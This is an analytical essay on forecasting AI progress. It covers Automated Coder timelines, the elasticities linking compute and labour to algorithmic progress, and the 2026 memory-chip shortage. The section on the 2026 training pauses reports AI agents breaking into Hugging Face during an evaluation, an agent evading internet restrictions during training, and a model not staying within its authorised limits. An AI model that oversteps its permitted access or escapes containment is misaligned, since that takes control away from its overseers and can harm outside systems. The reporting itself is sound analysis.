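| AI help already doubles engineers' speed | An uplift of 1.04 today adds about 23 months | A controlled trial finds much smaller gains than surveys do |
| Twentyfold uplift is enough | A requirement of 32 adds about 3.5 months | Companies keep engineers for reasons other than speed |
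| Suitable data improves as fast as algorithms | Lifland guesses that dates move somewhat later | Model-generated data proves unreliable |
| Computing power keeps growing | All the forecasting methods give later dates | Revenue or investment falls short |
| Nobody slows progress deliberately | Dates move later by up to the time lost | A safety incident, a law or an agreement between developers |

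The forecast depends heavily on today's uplift but little on the exact requirement, even though the requirement is the most speculative of the three inputs. The 1.04 figure for today's uplift is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound and comes from a METR study that found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2. METR believed its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

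Less obviously, the growth rate relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. On those figures, uplift minus one doubled every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this doubling time to about three and a half months, because the newer model was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthens it again to five. The group acknowledges that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but reasons that a constant bias would not explain the growth. According to a footnote, however, the 1.25 is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 is a geometric mean. The growth estimate therefore also assumes that the two surveys are comparable.

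The group used three methods to forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, and was encouraged that they gave similar dates. The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods aren't independent. Each estimates how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) an Automated Coder requires, and one shared model then forecasts when developers will reach that amount. If computing power grows more slowly than the model predicts, all three dates will be too early. The same people also chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

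The group also discovered that it had never been clear about whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government intervention. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some members explicitly assumed the opposite. In August the group settled the question by making every forecast conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. A search for "will" finds this condition but misses the ones about data and survey bias.

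### The training pauses of 2026

The condition came under strain almost immediately. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

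The Press Trust of India reported that in September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI then said that it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

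Taken literally, the condition failed at two leading developers within about three months. This makes the dates less useful for predicting when an Automated Coder will actually arrive, though it doesn't make the conditional forecast wrong.

The interruptions also affect the forecast in different ways. A shelved release matters little by itself, because the definition of an Automated Coder depends on what a company uses internally, but it could still reduce revenue, which is an input to one of the three methods. A training pause delays later models. The September pause may matter more for uplift, since engineers who can't use the best models with tools immediately lose part of their speed-up.

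The known delays so far are small. If all progress stopped for two weeks, the 21-month forecast would move by two weeks, far less than the two years between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's April medians. But if developers spent a quarter of their time paused and made no progress during the pauses, 21 months would become 28. The actual delay may be shorter, because algorithm research and data centre construction can continue during a pause.

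The evidence since then is mixed. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Anthropic's earlier pause does not seem to have stopped the acceleration that METR found at the company in October. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for developers to coordinate the pace of progress in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A coordinated slowdown could last much longer than one company's response to an incident.

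The pauses also show that making a forecast conditional on technical feasibility is ambiguous. The AI Futures Project gives government intervention as its example of a non-technical slowdown. OpenAI stopped because it could not reliably contain its own agents, which could count as a technical limit or as a choice to be careful. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the August update, considers it plausible that the reliability and alignment of AI systems will become the bottleneck for an Automated Coder. If so, even a forecast with this condition has to account for such pauses.

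### Rhodium Group's five assumptions

Someone who lists assumptions in public makes it possible to check them later. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, which the research firm published in early 2025, identifies five assumptions in American AI policy. For each one it describes the forces supporting the assumption, the "arrestors" that might defeat it, and what to watch, much as RAND's first three steps would. By late 2026, the five had fared differently:

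- **American controls will throttle China's production of AI chips and widen the US lead in hardware.** This remains open. The AI Futures Project still considers 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of AI computing power, but admits that it doesn't have a good sense of the real figure. A share that includes imported chips also says little about Chinese factories.
- **The United States can confine Chinese AI competition to China.** This has failed for models. Rhodium Group already noted the rapid adoption of DeepSeek's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In September 2026, SiliconANGLE reported a comparison in which Chinese companies had made the leading open-weight models.
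- **The United States can use its dominance in chips and cloud services to lock in other countries' dependence.** The policy behind this assumption did not survive. It was a central tenet of the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that limited most countries' access to advanced chips. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, that it would rescind it. American companies may keep their dominance without the rule.
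- **The United States can protect its investments in frontier models and stop rivals from free-riding on them.** This combines two claims, and only one has held. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies has kept growing faster, so cheap competitors have not yet destroyed the return on investment. But Chinese models are only about seven months behind the best American ones, by an estimate that the AI Futures Project cites.
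- **Energy demand will grow exponentially with AI, which will require a massive surge in power supply.** This has had no serious test. Rhodium Group expected the next two to three years of spending on large data centres to go ahead almost regardless, so a failure would hardly be visible before 2027 or 2028.

The results would be easier to judge if each entry had contained a single claim and a date. RAND's requirement of a time span would have helped most with energy.

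The list also omits the assumption that Washington would continue its policy. Rhodium Group discussed at length whether the controls would work, and expected Washington to extend the chip ban to the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with it. It said much less about whether Washington might relax the controls. Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, and announced in July that the government had promised to grant the licences.

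### Obvious only afterwards

That gap is easy to see now, which raises the main objection to the method. A forecast depends on countless conditions, and it may be possible to tell which one mattered only after the forecast has failed. In Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments on hindsight bias, people who knew how a historical or clinical case had ended judged that ending more probable than people who didn't know did. Anyone reviewing a failed forecast also knows the outcome, and can easily conclude that a careful list would have included the missing condition.

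Two success stories that Dewar chose himself cannot show how often the method finds the assumptions that later fail. In one, a manufacturer's plans assumed that the economy would keep booming. His team pointed this out in late 2000, which surprised the head of planning, and the market turned down before the company had fully considered the possibility of a downturn. In the other, his team found that a proposed military doctrine relied on an American lead in long-range weapons. The planners revised the doctrine, and the lead then grew more secure. Dewar acknowledges that it is difficult to measure how many surprises the method has prevented.

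Finding the right event may not be enough either. Dewar opens his book with a group of American officers in 1940, one of whom suggests that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii from the air. The others dismiss the idea without considering it. They seem to have failed at the second step, but judging them fairly would require the full list of attacks that officers were imagining at the time, most of which never came.

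The best reply is to write the list beforehand, date it, and keep every entry. Other people can then count the failed assumptions that weren't on the list and the ones marked as vulnerable that held, without relying on memory of what seemed obvious. Rhodium Group's list allows this despite its gap. The comparison RAND asked for is also possible if two teams forecast the same quantity and only one uses the method.

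The reply also doesn't require a complete list. Dewar and colleagues accept that planners can never know when they have found every important assumption, but expect the list to improve each time they repeat the exercise. A forecaster can still allow for missing assumptions. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly because of factors the model omits and partly because of unknown ones. The size of the adjustment is a guess, but he could make it without knowing which assumption he had missed.

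## Measuring how much rests on each assumption

The negation test identifies which assumptions a forecast depends on, but it doesn't show whether a failed assumption could delay the forecast date by a month or by a decade. Estimating the delay requires a model that links the assumption to the quantity being forecast. Economists usually express such a link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If time horizons had an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to training compute, 1% more compute would lengthen them by about 0.5%.

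### A model in which only compute matters

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* derives a link of this kind for METR's time horizons from two equations. In the first, the 50% time horizon *Y* is some function *F* of effective compute:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

Here *C* is training compute. *A* is an algorithmic multiplier, which doubles when better algorithms let developers get the same result from half the computation. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve:

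d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*E* is experimental compute, which developers use to test ideas. The constant *λ* sets how much progress speeds up with extra experiments, and *β* sets how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms improve.

If g(*X*) stands for the growth rate of *X*, the derivation takes four steps:

1. The time horizon depends on the product *AC*, so its growth rate is the growth rate of that product multiplied by an elasticity *γ*. This gives g(*Y*) = *γ*[g(*C*) + g(*A*)].
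2. Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that g(*A*) is proportional to *E*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. When experimental compute grows steadily, g(*A*) settles at the value where the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast. That value is (*λ*/*β*) × g(*E*).
3. If developers keep training and experimental compute in constant proportion, both grow at the same rate *g* as total research compute. Then g(*Y*) = *γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*)*g*.
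4. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that *γ* was constant too. If it stays constant, future horizon growth equals future compute growth multiplied by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth.

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of time horizons. In this model, compute contributes directly through larger training runs and indirectly through the experiments that improve algorithms. The paper cites an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, which makes the two effects about equal. A forecaster who credits half of past progress to algorithms, and assumes that a compute shortage would not slow that half, is rejecting the model's second equation.

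The strongest assumption is that research labour is not the constraint. The second equation has no term for human or AI researchers, so it rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI researchers speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. The paper acknowledges this and limits the model to the period before any such acceleration begins. It also assumes that developers turn new compute into finished models without delay and that *γ* stays the same after 2025.

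An appendix adds human researchers as a second input and assumes their number grows 1.6-fold a year regardless of compute growth. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Leaving out human researchers therefore seems to matter little, but leaving out AI researchers could matter much more because their number can grow far faster.

### What a compute slowdown would cost

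If *γ* is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among models trained with the same algorithms. The paper tests this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. It infers most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. A single slope fitted to all 30 data points explains most of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, with an *R*² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit).

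The line levels off slightly for the largest models. One reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest models had too little data for their size. After adjusting for this, the *R*² rises to 0.949. The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families and tests only the first equation. The comparison doesn't show what drives improvements in algorithms, because the algorithms are the same within each family.

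For its forecasts, the paper uses OpenAI's projection of its computing costs, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. The paper forecasts that AI systems will then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays the same milestone by seven years. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

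The dates are more an illustration of the method than a forecast, because the compute path is over a year old and later measurements have found faster horizon growth. They are also sensitive to the shape of the curve. Letting *γ* decline as compute grows, which fits the two families slightly better, raises the paper's estimated delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

A simpler example shows where the delay comes from. Suppose a system has a time horizon of 16 hours that doubles every four months. A 167-hour task, about a month of full-time work, is log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings away, or 13.5 months. Now suppose compute growth halves after six months. By then the horizon has completed 1.5 doublings, and each of the remaining 1.9 takes eight months, so the total wait is about 21 months. In general, if growth falls to a fraction *f* of its old rate after *s* months, a milestone that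 was originally *T* months away takes *s* + (*T* − *s*)/*f* months to reach. With the same slowdown, the wait for a 2,000-hour task, about a year of work, grows from 28 months to 50.

### Whether another input can replace compute

An input is essential only to the extent that other inputs cannot replace it. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Suppose a developer chooses the cheapest mix of compute and labour for a given amount of research. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the ratio of compute to labour in that mix rises by *σ*%. When *σ* is zero, the developer needs the two in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. Economists call inputs complements when *σ* is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

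A standard formula with a constant *σ* is

research effort = [*aK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *a*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

where *K* is research compute, *L* is labour and *a* is a weight between zero and one. At *σ* = 1, the formula becomes *K*^*a* × *L*^(1−*a*). The table shows what happens when a developer adds labour but no compute, starting from one unit of each with equal weights.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
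|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

When *σ* is below one, adding AI researchers can raise research effort only up to a limit set by compute. Compute also matters more as labour grows. At *σ* = 0.5, 1% more compute initially adds about 0.5% to research effort, but about 0.9% after labour increases tenfold. A dependency that looks minor in past data can therefore become the main one once AI makes research labour plentiful.

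Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* from the choices of four developers: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. If each developer minimises its costs, then

ln(compute per employee) = constant + *σ* × ln(wage/price of compute)

so the slope of a fitted line is an estimate of *σ*. It came out at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

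They then redefined the input as the number of near-frontier-scale experiments a developer can run. Larger frontier models may need larger experiments, because a method that works in a small model can fail in a big one. That number depends on research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run, so the equation gains training compute as another variable. The estimate of *σ* fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

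Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and developers spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as firms do when they can replace people with a cheaper input. But frontier training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the cost of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. On this reading, developers spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, as firms do when they can't manage without it.

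The data are too weak to show which reading is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio was constant. If it changed, both estimates could be wrong, and the one for frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption implies that the number of such experiments stayed constant. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. That would make research compute about nine times training compute, not a third of it, though the categories may not match exactly.

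The finding that compute and labour are substitutes is also more fragile than the headline number suggests. The estimate of *σ* behind it falls to 1.49 in data from 2020 onward, with a standard error of 0.67, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. The frontier estimate stays near or below zero in every check. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate of *σ*, but the estimate changed drastically. This seems to favour the frontier version slightly, although Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two.

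Even perfect complements would not quite justify the compute-only model. In the frontier version, the scarce input is research compute relative to the size of a frontier run. A developer could therefore run more frontier-scale experiments by adding research compute while keeping its training runs the same size.

In the example of the 167-hour task, the disagreement changes the forecast by about five months. If AI researchers completely replaced the missing experiments, algorithms would keep improving at their old rate, and slower compute growth would slow horizon growth only by limiting the size of training runs. With the 0.95 estimate, horizon growth would fall by about a quarter, and the task would be 16 months away instead of 21. It could be even closer if AI researchers sped up algorithmic progress.

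In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. For them, the open question is whether experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales. But researchers have already used scaling laws to extrapolate from very small models, and AI systems might get better at this. If researchers could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same chips would support a thousand times as many experiments.

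### Weights that change as the others grow

A single elasticity covers only one link, while a forecast usually depends on several in a row. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw AI research as a network of arrows, each with its own elasticity. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models contribute more research, and the research improves the algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. In their model, progress keeps accelerating without any growth in chips or staff if

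return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about one, because efficiency and effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The remaining factor must then exceed 1/6.5, so each extra index point has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

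Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. In early 2025, AI had almost no effect on productivity at Anthropic. The company's models had since gained 16 points, and its staff reported that AI made them four times as productive ((ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.09). The fourfold figure is probably too high, and a gain on engineers' tasks overstates the gain in total research effort, which also needs compute.

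An average over 16 points can still hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the recent figure would be 15%. Much of the gain may well have come late, because most of the rise in the surveys the AI Futures Project used came within seven months. METR's later estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic doesn't settle the matter, because progress can double in speed once without continuing to accelerate.

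Cunningham and colleagues then add five possible bottlenecks to the network: human labour, experimental compute, compute for running AI researchers, training data and training compute. A shortage of any of them weakens an arrow, so a loop whose strength is above one today can fall below one later. Early evidence suggests that AI research labour has limits of its own. METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, and the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns to spending on people fell much more slowly. The test covered one task, and the agents' curve came from a single run.

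Training compute may also be a bottleneck because it limits the gains from better algorithms. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved faster at large scales than at small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until developers have more compute. An AI that invented excellent algorithms on a fixed stock of chips would then gain very little.

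Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the same finding: researchers looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do. If this explanation is right, the measured dependence on compute is partly a product of the regime and could weaken once the regime ended. Data from 2019 to 2025 can't show how much it would weaken, because compute grew throughout.

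### Weight and uncertainty

One way to measure how much a forecast depends on an input is to change the input and see how far the forecast moves. Another is to estimate how much of the forecast's uncertainty would disappear if someone learned the input's true value. If an input has a large effect but is already known precisely, more research on it would barely reduce that uncertainty.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this measure to whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in chips or human researchers. In the model, AI must take over research tasks that only people can do now, and get cheaper to run on the tasks it already does, both fast enough. Each condition is met when its ratio exceeds one. The cost ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research inputs, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The central estimate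 of the ratio for taking over tasks is 3.45.

Tadepalli drew values for six uncertain inputs 200,000 times and checked whether both ratios exceeded one. They did in 49% of the draws, which Tadepalli warns is not the probability of such an acceleration. Each input's Sobol index is the share of the variance in the result that learning the input's exact value would remove on average. The index was 0.45 for the growth of efficiency, 0.11 for the growth of research inputs and 0.02 for the elasticity of substitution.

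Substitution may matter more than its low index suggests. The elasticity here applies to different research tasks, some done by people and others by AI. Its index is low because the takeover of tasks clears its threshold easily. Even with *σ* at zero, the central estimate of that ratio would be about 1.35. The model leaves out experimental and training compute, so these inputs appear to have no weight, and the indices provide no information about the dispute over frontier experiments.

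The two approaches make almost opposite assumptions about what improves algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that only compute does, while Tadepalli holds the stock of chips fixed and assumes that human and AI labour do. Tadepalli takes the estimate that algorithms account for 46% of horizon growth from the earlier paper. The same estimate of past growth can therefore lead to different forecasts of how much algorithms would contribute if compute stopped growing.

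### When one weak input spoils the product

In 1986, the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal in 1993. In this theory, the quality of the output comes from multiplying the qualities of all the parts, so one failed part can make the rest worthless.

Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, use the theory to build an index for companies that train large general-purpose models. They score the vulnerability *V* of five inputs from zero to one and combine the scores as

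index = 1 − (1 − *V*₁)^*α*₁ × … × (1 − *V*₅)^*α*₅

where the weights *α* add up to one. Each weight reflects a guess at how much production would suffer if the supply of that input fell by half.

| Input | Vulnerability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Energy | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Capital | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Talent | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Data | 0.29 | 0.05 |

The index came to 0.82 in November 2025, which Pirrone and colleagues call extreme vulnerability. With equal weights throughout, it was 0.55. Putting their published scores into the formula gives about 0.81 and 0.59, so there may be a small error in the calculation. When they varied the underlying data by up to 20%, the weighted index ranged from 0.76 to 0.87. The choice of weights therefore affects the index far more than the data errors they tested.

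The formula also allows more substitution between inputs than the theory behind it does. It is a product of powers whose exponents add up to one, which is the case *σ* = 1, so more of one input can always make up for less of another unless one of them falls to zero. Halving the capacity to supply data lowers the combined capacity by only 3%, and halving compute lowers it by 24%. If the inputs could not replace one another at all, the combined capacity would equal that of the weakest input, energy, and the index would be 0.90 whatever the weights.

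Pirrone and colleagues assign the maximum energy score whenever AI's energy use grows faster than world energy production. They put the two growth rates at 15% and 4% a year. But a small consumer can grow faster than total supply for many years without causing a shortage. When Pirrone and colleagues drop the one energy measure in which they had little confidence, the energy score becomes exactly 1, and so does the whole index. They take this as a sign that the energy constraint is severe, but it follows from the scoring rule.

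The index is more useful as a reminder that the answer depends on how broadly the forecaster defines an input. Compute as a whole may be hard to replace even if chips from one designer are not. Anthropic, for example, announced in October 2025 that it would spread its work across chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. The answer also depends on the time allowed for replacement, since a chip factory takes years to build. A forecaster should therefore estimate *σ* for a stated input over a stated period.

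### Data that would settle the disagreement

The most direct test would be an experiment, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. They concede that this would be expensive, and propose varying AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

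The survey could distinguish between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of *σ*. With equal weights, doubling the researchers alone would add nothing to research effort if *σ* were zero, and about 47% if it were 2.58. The survey would be much less useful for distinguishing moderate complements from moderate substitutes. The gain is 33% at *σ* = 0.5 and 46% at *σ* = 2, and managers probably can't judge their own progress that precisely. A question about ten times the researchers would separate the answers better, but few managers have experienced such a change.

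Company records could answer part of the question without an experiment. Chan and colleagues want developers to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Some of these figures have never been public. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but didn't give the share itself. Yearly figures for experimental and training compute would replace the assumption of a constant one-third.

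Even that series would show only what developers bought, and they may have run larger experiments because they could afford to. A better measure would be the size of the smallest experiment whose result still predicts what works in a frontier model. If that size has grown in step with frontier training runs, compute is probably a bottleneck. If it has stayed roughly the same, labour can replace much of the compute.

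Interruptions could also help, because they change how much compute a developer has for experiments for reasons unrelated to its research needs. During the training pauses of 2026, some chips may have been free for experiments while the number of researchers stayed about the same. If algorithms improved faster than usual in those weeks, that would suggest a shortage of compute for experiments had been limiting progress, although the analysis would have to account for restrictions on using the best models. Checking this would require records that only the companies have.

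## Compute supply: chips, memory and power

A forecaster who knows how strongly AI progress depends on compute still has to estimate how much compute there will be. That depends on a physical supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI processors, and the Taiwanese company TSMC etches them onto wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Packaging plants join processors and memory into finished AI chips. Server makers build the chips into machines, and data centres supply the machines with power and cooling.

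In the short run, extra capacity at one stage can't make up for a shortage at another, so output is limited by the stage with the least capacity, which is often not the one that gets the most attention. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that two million H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant manufacturing process. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the tighter constraints.

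### Lead times

Lead time is the delay between ordering capacity and using it, and it grows with the size of the order. Epoch AI gives these estimates, where the investment is what one developer spends on compute:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
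| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

A factory upgrade takes two years mainly because the machines, most of them from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive. A new factory takes about three years to build, plus time for permits. Data centre construction times vary a lot. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion will probably take four to five years.

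Longer lead times slow growth even when money is available, because investors are unlikely to commit it all at once. Nobody knows what a thousandfold expansion would earn, so investors will probably fund one step, see how the products sell, and then decide on the next. If each step multiplies compute by *m* and takes *L* years, compute grows by a factor of *m*^(1/*L*) a year. Tenfold steps give 3.2-fold yearly growth if each takes two years, but only 1.8-fold if each takes four.

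Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, though elsewhere in the same analysis it uses eight months and considers four months plausible. It applied the one-year figure to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay this to around 2035.

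The five-year delay depends heavily on investors waiting for results, but so far they don't seem to be waiting long. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Across the industry, Epoch AI sees some evidence that the 2.5-fold yearly growth in newly sold computing power has been slowing since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. A developer can keep its training runs growing for a year or two after growth in its total compute slows, by using a larger share of its chips for training.

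The same delays give forecasters warning. A new factory that will make chips in 2028 must already be under construction, so forecasters can estimate the most the industry could produce that year. The warning is roughly as long as the lead time, so it is longest for new factories and close to zero for rented chips. This estimate is only an upper limit, because planned factories may open late or never. It also doesn't cover whether customers will pay for all this capacity, and demand can fall much faster than supply can grow.

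### The memory shortage of 2026

Nearly every computer and phone uses DRAM as its working memory. HBM is stacked DRAM. Manufacturers make it from the same wafers as ordinary DRAM, so making more HBM leaves less capacity for ordinary memory. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites a Samsung executive who expects HBM to account for nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026. *AI與伺服器需求夯爆！集邦：2026年DRAM供應缺口至少6% 價格狂飆58%* (陳, 2025) reports that TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research company, had forecast only 9.1% for 2026. The two figures for 2026 probably use different units. TrendForce counted bits of memory, while the Samsung executive may have meant wafers. If so, the figures imply that a bit of HBM takes about 2.5 times as much factory capacity as an ordinary bit.

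Manufacturers moved wafers to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because it paid better. *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (Evertiq, 2025) reports that HBM cost more than four times as much as DDR5, the current standard for ordinary DRAM, in the second quarter of 2025. Then ordinary memory became scarce too. In October 2025, buyers with contracts paid $8.70 for a DDR5 chip that holds 16 gigabits, and by September 2026 they were paying $48. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) takes these prices from an earnings call by Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company.

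Engadget reports that HBM now costs only about 30% more than ordinary DRAM. A wafer of ordinary memory may therefore earn more than a wafer of HBM, as TrendForce had predicted for 2026. If so, AI chip designers have to pay more to keep manufacturers making HBM. The bank Macquarie expects HBM prices to more than double in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026).

Macquarie also estimates that memory makes up about a third of spending on AI data centres. If all of that memory doubled in price, the same data centre would cost a third more, and a fixed budget would buy a quarter less computing power. This one-time loss of about 0.12 orders of magnitude would equal three to four months of growth at the present rate of 0.40 orders of magnitude a year.

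Buyers of other electronics have absorbed much of the shortage so far. The research firm IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall 16.7% in 2026, while AI data centres are on course to use about 70% of the world's DRAM. This makes AI's dependence on total memory supply harder to see, but AI companies can't keep taking memory from other buyers, since going from 70% to all of it would give them only 1.4 times as much. TrendForce expected total DRAM supply to grow 20% in 2026. If that rate continued for two years and AI companies took everything, they would have about twice as much new memory per year as now. Over the same period, the computing power of new chips would rise about sixfold at its present growth rate. Chips would have to deliver three times as much computing power per bit of memory, or growth in computing power would slow.

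Memory buyers have few alternatives because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron produce about 90% of the world's DRAM. Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment bank Nomura that SK hynix has almost half of the HBM market. Chinese manufacturers could add competition, but TrendForce noted that restrictions on buying equipment limited their expansion. Team Group's chief executive, Gerry Chen, complained that even with contracts the company could not get enough memory and had to pay 30% to 50% more on the open market.

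### When the shortage might end

SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. It argues that AI raises productivity and revenue, which pays for more data centres, and that spending will spread from a few large companies to ordinary businesses and governments. It says difficult manufacturing and long construction times limit supply. One of its new plants, a $13 billion project, will not start up until 2030, according to Root.cz.

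Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects memory supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Engadget quotes him as referring to calendar years, but Digitec's *Trendforce* reports that he meant Micron's fiscal years, which end about four months earlier.

Digitec also describes TrendForce's two scenarios from November 2026. In the base case, ordinary DRAM prices level off in the second half of 2027 and start falling in the first quarter of 2028. In the bear case, which is pessimistic for manufacturers, prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027.

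| Forecaster | Forecast | Main assumptions | What the forecaster gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Shortage through 2030 | AI spending keeps growing and broadening, and new plants take years | Higher prices, longer contracts, a higher share price |
| Micron | Much tighter supply in 2027 and 2028 | Demand outgrows the factory space it plans to add | Better terms for output it has yet to sell |
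| Team Group | Worst until mid-2027, no balance before late 2028 | AI servers keep taking most of the output | Wider profit margins while prices rise |
| TrendForce, base case | Falling prices from early 2028 | New capacity opens and server growth slows | Sells research, with no obvious stake in either direction |
| TrendForce, bear case | Falling prices from late 2027 | Server makers run down stocks, smaller cloud companies cut back, US export controls tighten | As above |

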